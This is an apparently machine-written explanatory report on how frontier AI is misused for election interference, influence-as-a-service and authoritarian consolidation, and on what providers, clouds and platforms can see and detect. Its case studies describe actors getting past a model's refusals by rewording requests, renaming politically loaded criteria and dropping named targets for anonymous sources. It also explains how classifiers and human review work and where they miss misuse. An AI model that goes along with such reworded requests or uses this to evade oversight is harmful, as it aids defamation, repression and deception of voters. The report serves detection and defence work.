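# Recognising the misuse of frontier AI for coups, authoritarian consolidation and election interference

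## Who can see how an AI model is being used

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, called providers in this report, run these models and give customers access to them. Parties, ministries and campaign firms use the models for ordinary office work such as drafting, translating, summarising and writing software. Some people also use them to seize power unlawfully, entrench it or distort an election. The actor is the person or group behind a suspected misuse. Several intermediaries may sit between the actor and the provider, such as a cloud platform, a reseller, a software contractor, a consultancy or a front organisation. Each holds part of the record of how the model was used, and usually nobody has the complete record.

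### Four threats that predate AI

Powell and Thyne (2011), whose data cover coup attempts since 1950, define a coup as an open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting leader by unconstitutional means. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor rations was a mutiny rather than a coup, because nobody challenged the prime minister. In a failed coup in Peru in November 1992, soldiers under a retired general, Jaime Salinas Sedó, planned to overthrow President Alberto Fujimori, but the government foiled the plot and arrested the conspirators.

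The soldiers were reacting to a self-coup, in which a leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra power. On 5 April 1992 Fujimori, with the army's support, had dissolved Congress, announced a "reorganisation" of the judiciary and sent a tank to the steps of the parliament building. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) distinguishes such rapid moves from ordinary coups, in which other elites topple the leader. Goldsmith counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, but warns that scholars disagree about what counts as one.

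Authoritarian consolidation is the gradual removal of checks on those in power, including by surveillance and repression. Many of its steps are legal or nearly so. Leaders can restrict the media and civil society while leaving formal institutions in place, as the democracy researcher Carolina Plescia explains in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*. The V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems, found nearly a quarter of countries moving towards autocracy in 2025. Its most prominent example is the United States, where, according to the institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the executive has dismantled checks and balances at record speed, though elections remain largely unaffected so far.

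Election interference is a covert effort to change whether people vote, how they vote or how officials count the votes. In 2016 Russian military intelligence broke into the servers of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party in the United States, and copied thousands of emails. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes how the hackers then invented an activist persona, offered the emails to journalists and released more of them through WikiLeaks. The party's chair resigned. The hack and leak together were also an influence operation, an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it.

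### One request and the six parties around it

Suppose a consultancy works for a candidate for governor. An employee opens a campaign-writing product and asks for thirty short posts about hospital closures, in the voice of local parents. The product adds its own instructions and sends the request through an API, the connection between a customer's software and a model, to Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from many providers. There, one of Anthropic's Claude models writes the posts. They return through Bedrock and the product to the employee, who puts them on a social network.

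A campaign's request to an AI model can look the same whether the text is ordinary advertising copy that the campaign will publish under its own name or a script for thirty invented parents.

| Party | What it can record | What it cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | The client, the brief, the contract, where the text went | Who stands behind a client that is itself a front |
| Software firm | Each user's logins, addresses, prompts and answers | What the user did with the text after copying it |
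| Cloud platform | The software firm's account and bill; for some models, prompts and answers | The consultancy, unless its name turns up in a prompt |
| Provider | On this route, no prompts or answers | The consultancy, the client and the task |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount, date | The prompts, the model and the purpose |
| Social network | Posts, posting accounts, times, addresses, reactions | How the text came about, and who ordered it |

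The software firm may be the only company able to connect a suspicious prompt to the consultancy, because requests from all its customers can reach the cloud under one account. If Amazon's cloud business, AWS, detects a possible violation, it may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation. In this example the email goes to the software firm, which may not have kept the logs it needs to answer.

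How much the cloud platform stores depends on the model. Under AWS's *Data retention*, a request to Claude Opus 4.8 leaves no stored prompt or answer, whatever setting the customer picks. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS staff may read what the checks flag, though some enterprise customers have an exemption until the end of 2026. Anthropic does not receive the content in either case, because the models run in accounts that belong to the Bedrock team, and AWS states that providers have no access to those accounts. Microsoft's cloud had a similar restriction in early 2025. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee told a customer that prompts were stored for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access them (Singh, 2025).

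These arrangements can change within months, so any statement about who can see what needs a date. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. By October, AWS had made this a legacy setting under which no data leaves AWS's own systems.

If the software firm had bought access directly, the provider would hold far more data. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API customers' prompts and answers, along with the results of its automated checks, for up to 30 days. An account's usage records also include account details, billing information and usage statistics. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, and they then become responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules.

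The payment firm probably sees the least, since the consultancy's card payment looks like any other software subscription. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a social network usually sees an operation only once its content is circulating, whereas the provider may see it while the actor is still choosing targets and writing material, but can no longer see it once it goes live.

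A government is not part of this chain. It can monitor the posts that appear publicly, or it can ask or compel one of the companies for its records, though even a court order cannot recover text that nobody stored.

### The five parts of an access pattern

An access pattern describes who uses a model, when, how much, for what tasks and where the output goes. Providers' published cases illustrate each part, but each can look much the same in innocent use.

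An AI provider can find clues to a user's identity beyond the name on the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails to American state officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consultancy supposedly based in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland, rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong, and connected through VPNs, which mask a user's location. Neither clue is conclusive, because plenty of mainlanders work in Hong Kong, and journalists, companies and dissidents all use VPNs for good reasons. Some users identify themselves more directly. A few members of a Cambodian fraud network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

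Timing also helped in the Hong Kong case, because the accounts were busiest during mainland business hours. Those hours indicate only a time zone, so they are weak evidence unless other clues support them.

Anthropic found that one person working alone in rural Bangladesh ran a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. This generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in about a hundred batches. A lawful newsroom or online shop could easily generate more in a day, so the regularity of the batches was more informative than their number.

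The task's purpose was clear because the actor had named the program "fake_news_3.py" and written that nobody knew the news was fake. Most tasks are harder to interpret, because campaigns lawfully study voters and write persuasive messages, and teachers and researchers have reason to ask for samples of false news. In the hospital example, any deception lies in what the consultancy does afterwards.

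That makes the output's destination the most telling part, and the provider has the poorest view of it. The Bangladeshi stories were meant for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic found matching videos on all three but could not identify the channels that had carried the full output. The provider also cannot tell from the text how much harm follows. In another case, OpenAI saw some posts get tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch get almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

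### How providers look for misuse

Most detection starts with a classifier, a program that scores prompts and answers for signs of a particular kind of abuse. It can process far more traffic than any staff could read, but it misses some abuse and flags some harmless use. The usual next step, as Microsoft described it in 2025, is for authorised employees to look at content that a classifier has flagged, or that seems to belong to an abusive pattern of use, and confirm or correct the finding. They do not review content from customers with an approved exemption.

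Investigators then try to find out who is behind the account and what happened to the output. To answer the second question, they have to look beyond the provider's own data to public websites, journalists' reports and information from other companies. Investigations can also begin without a classifier's alarm. Some of Anthropic's cases grew out of existing investigations into a region, and one began with a tip from an outside research group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, with misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favourably.

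Account clustering is the search for traces that several accounts share, such as an address, a payment method, a reused template or a server. It produces an account cluster, a set of accounts that the same people probably run. The Bangladeshi actor rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In a different case, about 70 news sites looked independent but shared one technical deployment, which led investigators to a single account. Shared traces can also have innocent explanations, since colleagues in one office share an internet address and strangers on the same VPN service may too.

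Even a good investigation by one provider covers only what passed through its own model. Claude could not produce images at the time, so the Bangladeshi actor probably took the image descriptions to another company's system, where Anthropic could not see them. The published cases are also only the operations that providers could see, caught and chose to write about, and Anthropic calls its examples notable and novel rather than typical. They are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how common political misuse is, especially on cloud platforms that keep the content from the provider.

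### Why a political surge is normal

Interest in politics rises during political events, and Wikipedia readership gives a rough idea of how much. Its article on self-coups had 16,991 views in the 30 days to 26 February 2026, according to *Self-coup* (2026) from GlyphSignal, a site that tracks readership. The busiest day brought 1,757 views, about three times the daily average, but that does not suggest that three times as many people were planning a self-coup. There is little reason to expect AI users to be less curious, although Wikipedia readers are not a sample of them.

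In the week before a vote, the consultancy in the example may well ask for ten times its usual number of posts. Its rivals will do the same. Reporters will check claims, officials will translate polling instructions, and voters will ask what a candidate stands for. During protests, organisers and police ask about the right to assemble. In a war, ministries, aid agencies and refugees have urgent reasons to ask about troops, borders and emergency powers.

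People who misuse AI time their work to moments such as elections, and Anthropic lists several influence operations aimed at national elections. But lawful political use surges at the same time and is far larger, so a filter based on topic and date would mostly catch ordinary people. Suspicion requires evidence that cannot be explained by timing, such as a false identity or output that appears under the names of people who do not exist.

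### The Breakout Scale

After someone exposes an influence operation, the next step is to establish whether it reached anybody. The usual measure is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed to help researchers compare operations that are still running. It tracks how material spreads from the place where the actor first plants it. Each rating applies to a particular moment, so an operation's rating can rise and later fall.

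1. The material stays within one community on one platform. A Polish operation in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, failed to catch on and was back at zero within a couple of hours.
2. The material either reaches new communities on a single platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading on any of them. Spamouflage Dragon, a network that favoured the Chinese government, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and they reacted to one another.
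3. Several communities on several platforms pick it up, but the mainstream media do not. The conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon passed through this stage. It rarely lasts, because a story that travels so far attracts reporters.
4. Mainstream media carry it. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations that an Iranian operation had planted on a fake website.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats it. The musician Roger Waters did so with the false claim, which the Russian and Syrian governments were spreading, that the White Helmets rescue group was fake.
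6. It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence. The theft and release of the Democratic emails belongs here because of the resignations that followed.

Providers now use the scale for AI-assisted operations. Most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and the material reached its widest real audiences when state broadcasters carried it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that in October 2026 OpenAI rated two operations at four and five, the first it had reported that it considered high-impact.

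An operation can reach a high category without having a large effect. In May 2016 Russian trolls called two opposing rallies in Houston, and the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms, which is enough for Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally and perhaps 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo acknowledges this gap and describes the scale as an approximation of potential impact. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. That is the right standard for effect, but analysts can rarely apply it while an operation is under way.

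The Breakout Scale also fits some kinds of misuse poorly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds it suitable for operations meant to go viral but inadequate for those that don't seek wide exposure. A message written for one legislator could matter a great deal and never leave Category One. The scale is even less suited to coups and authoritarian consolidation. It has no category for a plotter who has a model draft an emergency decree, or a ministry that uses one to sort through lists of dissidents, since either might never publish anything.

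## Companies that sell political influence: the cases of Malaysia and Congo

A client can pay a company to run a covert influence campaign. The company opens the AI account, rents the servers and registers the websites, so the client's name need not appear on any of them. Anthropic calls this "influence-as-a-service". In 2025 it described one such network, which had about 100 invented personas, and its September 2026 threat report describes larger ones. One business sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Another ran about 70 fake news sites for readers on six continents, and some signs pointed to a client with an interest in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

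Neither business needed Anthropic's strongest models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the more capable Fable and Mythos classes came up only in one case of model copying. Anthropic removed just one Claude account in each of the two influence cases, whereas the lone Bangladeshi actor had used 29.

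### The Malaysian platform

Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that denies involvement. The seller presented the product as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The account holder used Claude to build the part of the system that chose targets. It used census figures, election data and millions of voter records to profile voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The aim was to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in the country's politics.

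The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X to spread messages. Each behaved like an ordinary user's account for a while before joining a campaign. Dashboards built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, tracked the likes and views these accounts produced for each target, and users could set how many artificial views each target should get. One request, in support of the sitting prime minister, was for a million artificial views on his account.

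The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior government official. Anthropic could not verify them because they came from the actor's own software. A company that sells influence also has a reason to show its clients large numbers.

The platform also had its own news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from 10 May 2026. It copied reports by Malaysian journalists, had the model rewrite them several times and published them under invented names. It also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, such as Sputnik and Xinhua, without naming the source. The reprints are weak evidence of a Russian or Chinese client, because any fake newsroom needs material and these articles are free and plentiful. A linked YouTube channel posted one video.

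The most aggressive product was a set of fabricated intelligence dossiers that made false allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude looked for evidence to support allegations against named people and found none. It identified one of the dossiers as material for political defamation and refused to continue. It also refused all or part of other requests, for instance when the wording openly described a psychological operation. The actor then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

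The refusals therefore slowed the work without stopping it, but they left a record that was useful to investigators. A single request for a background file on a politician is ordinary, but when someone asks for one after being refused a smear, an investigator can tell what the file is for. Anthropic could see that sequence, while someone who received only the finished dossier could not.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it found no sign that the material had spread into genuine communities. A client could have used the constituency profiles to plan a campaign, or quietly given a dossier to a journalist, without affecting the rating.

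The seller also pursued a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC). Anthropic found no evidence that the seller won the contract.

### Seventy news sites and a French advertising agency

Anthropic traced the network of news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented staff writers. Each site had a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts, most created in June and July 2025, commented on the articles and shared them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for audiences in countries including the United States, Brazil, France and Congo.

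Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. The prompts always specified the same format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the site, so that software could publish the results automatically and the sites would rise in search rankings. The system rewrote some stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. It added a political angle to stories that had none, and changed the setting of others to unrelated countries, dropping the original context.

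On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The tone varied to suit readers in different regions, and X accounts shared the links. The articles carried the names of invented local reporters, unlike the news agency reports that independent newsrooms sometimes publish at the same moment.

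Anthropic concluded from indirect evidence that the network changed its politics according to who was paying. An advertising agency can also make money from search traffic, and political stories attract readers, so it could run a network with no fixed ideology without having any political clients. The fake commenters and the coordinated Congo articles are harder to explain as attempts to attract search traffic.

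The evidence that a client with an interest in Congo was behind the network is also mixed. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on the country, but the 318 articles about it make up less than 4% of the total. The articles typically supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and on Rwanda. The behaviour of the fake accounts is better evidence, because a company that sells influence will probably send its fake followers where a client wants them. In the network's first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to Congo, and the network's Congo page was its most shared. Anthropic thought one or more customers with a stake in the conflict might be behind the activity, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government directed the activity.

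This operation also got a Category Two rating. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real people, and both cases suggest that AI has made material much cheaper to produce but hasn't made it much easier to find an audience. But Anthropic interrupted both operations early, so these results are a poor guide to what either would have achieved with another year.

### Which signs each party could see

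Several companies and public bodies could have noticed parts of these operations, and some of the signs were in public view.

| Sign | Who could see it | Lawful activity that resembles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An order for a million artificial views | Anthropic, in the work on the dashboard | A paid advertisement with a target number of views |
| A refused request that returned in milder words | Anthropic | A user rephrasing an innocent request that the model misread |
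| One story in versions for opposite political camps | Anthropic, or a reader who found both versions | A debating exercise or a test of campaign messages |
| Dozens of news domains from one country within ten weeks | The registrar, if one company handled them all | A publisher launching local titles |
| About 70 news sites on one deployment | The hosting company | A media group with shared software |
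| Hundreds of new accounts commenting on the same outlets | X | People joining during a political crisis |
| Near-identical articles within three minutes | Anyone monitoring the sites | Newspapers printing the same agency report |
| Millions of voter records in a contractor's hands | The contractor, and whoever supplied the records | A party's ordinary campaign database |

Anthropic had the advantage of seeing the purpose of the work, because the prompts and code contained the artificial views, the instructions for rewriting and the seller's marketing language. Anthropic found the Malaysian account through its internal detection systems, then used traces from that account to map the domains, servers and fake profiles. In the Congo case, it was already investigating influence operations in the region.

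X was best placed to detect the fake audience because it could compare the accounts' addresses, creation dates and habits, and check whether views came from people or software. A hosting company would know that the 70 sites belonged to one customer, but this is common for media groups, and the host would have had no reason to read the articles. Similarly, registrars sell domains in bulk every day and do not normally check whether a site that calls itself a newspaper employs reporters.

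An election commission probably had the least information about these companies' work. It may know which parties received a copy of the electoral roll, and it may later read their spending returns. But a party can pass its copy to a contractor, and the return may list the payment to that contractor only as "digital services". If the client was not a party, it may not have filed a return.

Anyone watching the sites closely on 11 September 2025 could have noticed the Congo articles. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disrupted the operations in its report between December 2025 and August 2026, so the articles appeared at least eleven weeks before Anthropic acted. France and Romania have searched public material for such coordination themselves. A government doing the same could have found the news network without Anthropic's help, and perhaps identified the agency behind it by asking the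 registrar and the host. The constituency profiles and the dossiers would have been much harder to find, because the actor had no need to publish them.

Anthropic has since published some of the identifying traces, including the shared deployment identifier and a sample of the fake outlets, so other companies can search their own records for the rest.

### How a vendor hides the client

Suppose a minister's aide hires a vendor to make a policy look popular. The aide signs a contract for "media monitoring" and gives instructions by telephone. The vendor's employee types the request into Claude, using an account the vendor pays for, and the vendor's software sends the posts to fake profiles. The AI provider can at best identify the vendor, and the social network can see only the profiles. Neither has dealt with the aide.

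A platform further separates the client from the AI model, because the client can log in to the vendor's dashboard and choose a target from a menu without using the model directly. If the vendor used the model mainly to write the software, the provider may see the dashboard being built but almost nothing of its later use. Closing the account then has a limited effect, because the vendor still has the finished code. The Next Web describes a similar problem in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a state surveillance system. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

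Vendors can also serve several clients through the same sites. When one group of sites supports the left in one country and a government's mining policy in another, an investigator cannot infer a single sponsor from the politics of the content. Ordinary commercial work can help hide an operation too. In two of the cases in Anthropic's report, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the influence operation alongside its normal business, so a large AI bill and a steady flow of copywriting requests would have looked routine.

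The Malaysian material favours the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, with artificial views for him and false allegations against an opposition politician, but this does not establish who the client was. Someone close to the government may have paid for the work, or a supporter may have done so without telling anyone in office. The vendor was hoping to win a contract from a government body, so it may also have produced the material as a demonstration. Anthropic did not name a customer, and the request alone is not evidence that Anwar knew about it.

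Invoices, bank transfers and messages between vendor and client would settle the question. The vendor has these records and its bank has some of them, but the AI provider usually has none. A court in the vendor's country could order the vendor to hand them over, but a foreign regulator would normally need that country's help to get them.

### Why lawful campaigns look similar

Voter profiling is a normal part of campaigning. In many countries parties can lawfully obtain the electoral roll and combine it with census data to decide which doors to knock on. They write different messages for different districts and track how many people respond. A consultancy working for a candidate for governor could ask Claude to build a dashboard covering every district in the state, and most of the code might be identical to the Malaysian platform's.

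The data can be just as sensitive. In another case in Anthropic's report, a hacker broke into a political campaign management platform and took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions. The platform was the victim, so holding records of voters' opinions is poor evidence of misuse by itself, though campaigns have good reason to protect such records.

Even the seller's cover story resembled a real business, since companies that investigate disinformation also collect fake profiles, study how they behave and write reports on political figures. The Malaysian dashboard differed from theirs because it controlled fake accounts instead of counting them.

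With so many lawful users, even a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,010 accounts use a model to process voter data and ten of them run fake audiences. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 109 accounts, 100 of which belong to lawful campaigns. The same problem exists whenever the misuse is rare.

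Banning every flagged account could distort an election. A party that loses its software three days before the vote may have no time to appeal, while its rival keeps working. Invented journalists, artificial views and allegations the writer knows are unsupported are much better grounds for a ban than a voter list. Even these can be innocent, for example when a researcher is testing a social network's defences with its permission, so somebody still has to check.

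### The investigation in Malaysia

BBS responded to Anthropic's report within a day. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) quotes a statement from 11 September in which the company denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". BBS said it was reviewing whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without permission, and that it planned to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* summarised the denial differently, as a case of similar company names. The two accounts do not fit together well, because a similar name would point to a different company, while misused assets would mean that the traces did lead to BBS. Malaysiakini's account deserves more weight because it quotes the statement directly.

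Anthropic says it found clear links to BBS. Links to the company's domains or servers could still result from misuse by a former employee, and nobody has yet settled the matter publicly. The Turkish trade registry lists two owners, each with half the shares, but it does not show who the company's clients are.

*Laporan Anthropic* (Haizan, 2026) reports that the MCMC also issued a denial on 11 September, saying that it had taken no part in the activities and that they were outside its functions and mandate. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the vendor had sought a contract, apparently without success. The MCMC is nevertheless in an awkward position, because it is now investigating a company that wanted it as a customer, and the case includes a request to promote the head of government.

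Neow Choo Seong, an official of the Malaysian Chinese Association, asked why a private technology company had found the operation before the authorities did. He wanted the MCMC, the national cybersecurity agency and the police to investigate jointly, with a general election approaching, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). A joint inquiry would make the result less dependent on the MCMC, although all three bodies are part of the same state.

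Sheik Mazrul (2026) reported in *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations* that the opposition member Wan Saiful Wan Jan raised the question about the prime minister in parliament in October. Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of Anwar's party, declined to say whether the prime minister should respond and left any explanation to those involved.

In a written reply on 17 November, the communications ministry told parliament that the MCMC was seeking more information from Anthropic and would then decide what to do. Vila Camino (2026) reported in *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* that the regulator wanted to establish who was behind the operation, and that the government was drafting a law on AI governance. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not said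 when the operation began or how long it lasted.

By 23 November, more than ten weeks after the report, the investigation had stalled. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reports that the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament the MCMC had no new information because Anthropic had not replied. Wan Saiful complained that the answer was identical to one from 11 November.

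Companies other than Anthropic may also have evidence. Anthropic's report lists domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts from the Malaysian operation, and each can be traced to a company that may have customer records. X can examine the profiles, the hosts may know who paid for the servers, and Turkish prosecutors could seek the vendor's files. Some of these records may not last, because companies delete old logs and a vendor that knows about an investigation has time to delete its files.

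## Russian front organisations in Latin America and the Central African Republic

A front organisation has its own name, staff and stated purpose, but somebody else secretly controls it. The fronts in Latin America and the Central African Republic concealed that Russians ran them, whereas the companies in Istanbul and France concealed who was paying them. The Latin American front hid Russian control even from its own employees.

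OpenAI described the Latin American case in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which also covers Iranian actors who placed articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote mainly in Russian and seemed to be in Russia. They used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from there. OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research centre.

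### A research centre with real researchers

The Social Research Center described itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The actors used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI believes the researchers worked in good faith and did not know their employer was Russian.

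Studies of Indian migrants have no obvious use to Russia, so they were probably valuable because they were genuine. A journalist who looked up the centre would find real work by real authors, and might then trust it on other subjects. OpenAI called this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

The actors reached the public through the researchers but used ChatGPT themselves. If a centre like this had its staff use their own AI accounts, a provider would have even less evidence to work with, because it would see a real person, under a real name, asking honest questions about migration.

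The rest of the campaign was cruder. The actors used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Much of the material attacked Ukraine. In Ecuador, a TikTok video falsely claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and fake recordings made it sound as if the Ukrainian consul had insulted Ecuadorians. In Peru, the actors posed as education officials from Lima and told schools in writing to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow has used for decades to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They then claimed to have placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media.

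They also interfered in domestic politics. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz. In Argentina, the actors took credit for anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and for a false story that President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs.

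### Reports to an unknown superior

The actors mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

OpenAI learned more from the reports than it could have from the propaganda. A script for a fake recording can come from an intelligence service, a local party or a prankster, and an investigator who finds one learns only what the recording was for. The reports covered wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing. Johnson explains that OpenAI concluded from these details that the Russian group probably controlled the research centre, rather than just observing it or working for it.

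The actors also came back and described their results, or at least what they wanted a superior to believe the results were. Providers rarely see the results of misuse. The same accounts connected events that people would otherwise have had little reason to compare, such as school events in Lima and graffiti in Buenos Aires.

Most reports of this kind are innocent. Charities tell their donors how many articles they have placed, how many schools they have reached and what their staff cost, so a classifier for political persuasion would probably not flag such a report. The suspicious parts were the invented director and the emails in the name of a public office.

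### What the Category Five rating rests on

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the level at which a celebrity or politician repeats the material. The public evidence for Dark Clark consists mostly of responses disputing its claims. The fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined the Ecuadorian recruitment video in March, and the Bolivian government denied the claim about the water supply. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the Peruvian school events had appeared in the media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

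Other details, including the claim that some schools obeyed the false instructions and sent back photographs, depend on the actors' own reports. Subordinates have as much reason as vendors to inflate their results, and OpenAI found that some of these reports exaggerated the actors' successes or took credit for events that had happened without them.

The fact-check, the denial and the articles are the only evidence that comes from anyone other than the actors, and they are enough to show that the material spread well beyond the actors' own accounts. But the denial does not reliably show how many people the rumour reached. A government may deny a rumour because many people believe it or because it would be dangerous if they did, and a threat to La Paz's water during protests would justify a quick denial in either case.

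The rating is even weaker evidence of any political effect. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion. The Bolivian protests began before the recording came out, and a denial does not show that the recording led anyone to join them.

### The radio station in Bangui

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking actor in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used a Claude account to run a daily content operation through a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo (98.9 FM). Anthropic labels the case GTG-04001. The Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force that Yevgeny Prigozhin led, created and funded the station in 2017, according to research Anthropic cites from INPACT, a European organisation that investigates covert networks.

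The actor supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Most of the activity Anthropic sampled favoured the government and Wagner and attacked France and the opposition. The actor told Claude to remove formatting habits typical of AI text so the output would pass as a Central African journalist's work. The actor also coordinated with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS. The national broadcaster gave the operation airtime in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists.

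Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. The station already had listeners, so the actor in Bangui, unlike the operators of the Malaysian platform, did not have to build an audience with fake accounts.

The actor also used Claude for the station's personnel work. Claude drafted job descriptions, a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The actor had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the criteria gave weight to politics, the actor renamed them in neutral terms and continued the scoring.

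As with Dark Clark, the management documents are better evidence of control than the broadcasts. A presenter may praise the president out of conviction, but a contract that allows dismissal for disloyalty is much clearer evidence of control. Unlike the researchers in Latin America, staff who read the contract knew that their employer wanted loyalty to Russia, though they did not necessarily know who was directing the station or that AI was assessing their work.

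### Why it was also authoritarian consolidation

This operation supported the government in power, whereas foreign influence operations often try to weaken one. Some of the work went beyond persuasion. The actor regularly updated records on opposition politicians, forged communications from the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence, and tried to get Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the actor switched to attributing material to anonymous sources.

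*În interiorul ultimului bastion Wagner din Africa* (Coșlea, 2026) reports that President Faustin-Archange Touadéra called Wagner in to protect his rule in 2018, in return for gold and diamonds. That date does not quite fit, since Wagner would then have founded its radio station before the invitation. Anyone who profits from such a deal has a reason to keep the president in office, so Russia's interest overlapped with his. The Russian presence was also prominent in politics. *Wagner stronghold in CAR holds the line despite Kremlin shakeup* (Clery and Smolchenko, 2025) describes a mural of Vladimir Putin, Touadéra and Russian fighters that appeared in the country shortly before its presidential and parliamentary elections.

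This evidence does not establish that Touadéra ordered the work or knew about it. Anthropic describes the operation as entirely foreign-run and directed by the Russian state. The actor prepared several texts for the presidency's spokesperson, but the drafts do not prove that the spokesperson requested or used them. The forgeries suggest some distance between the government and the operation, because a fully involved government could have issued real documents. The operation can still reasonably be called consolidation, because a foreign actor can help remove the checks on a president without the president's consent.

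A ministry's press office may also use AI to write favourable scripts, follow what opposition politicians say and assess its staff, as political parties do. But a press office would not need to forge letters from the ministry or hide that foreigners were writing its local news.

### The Burke Institute and the Moldovan editor

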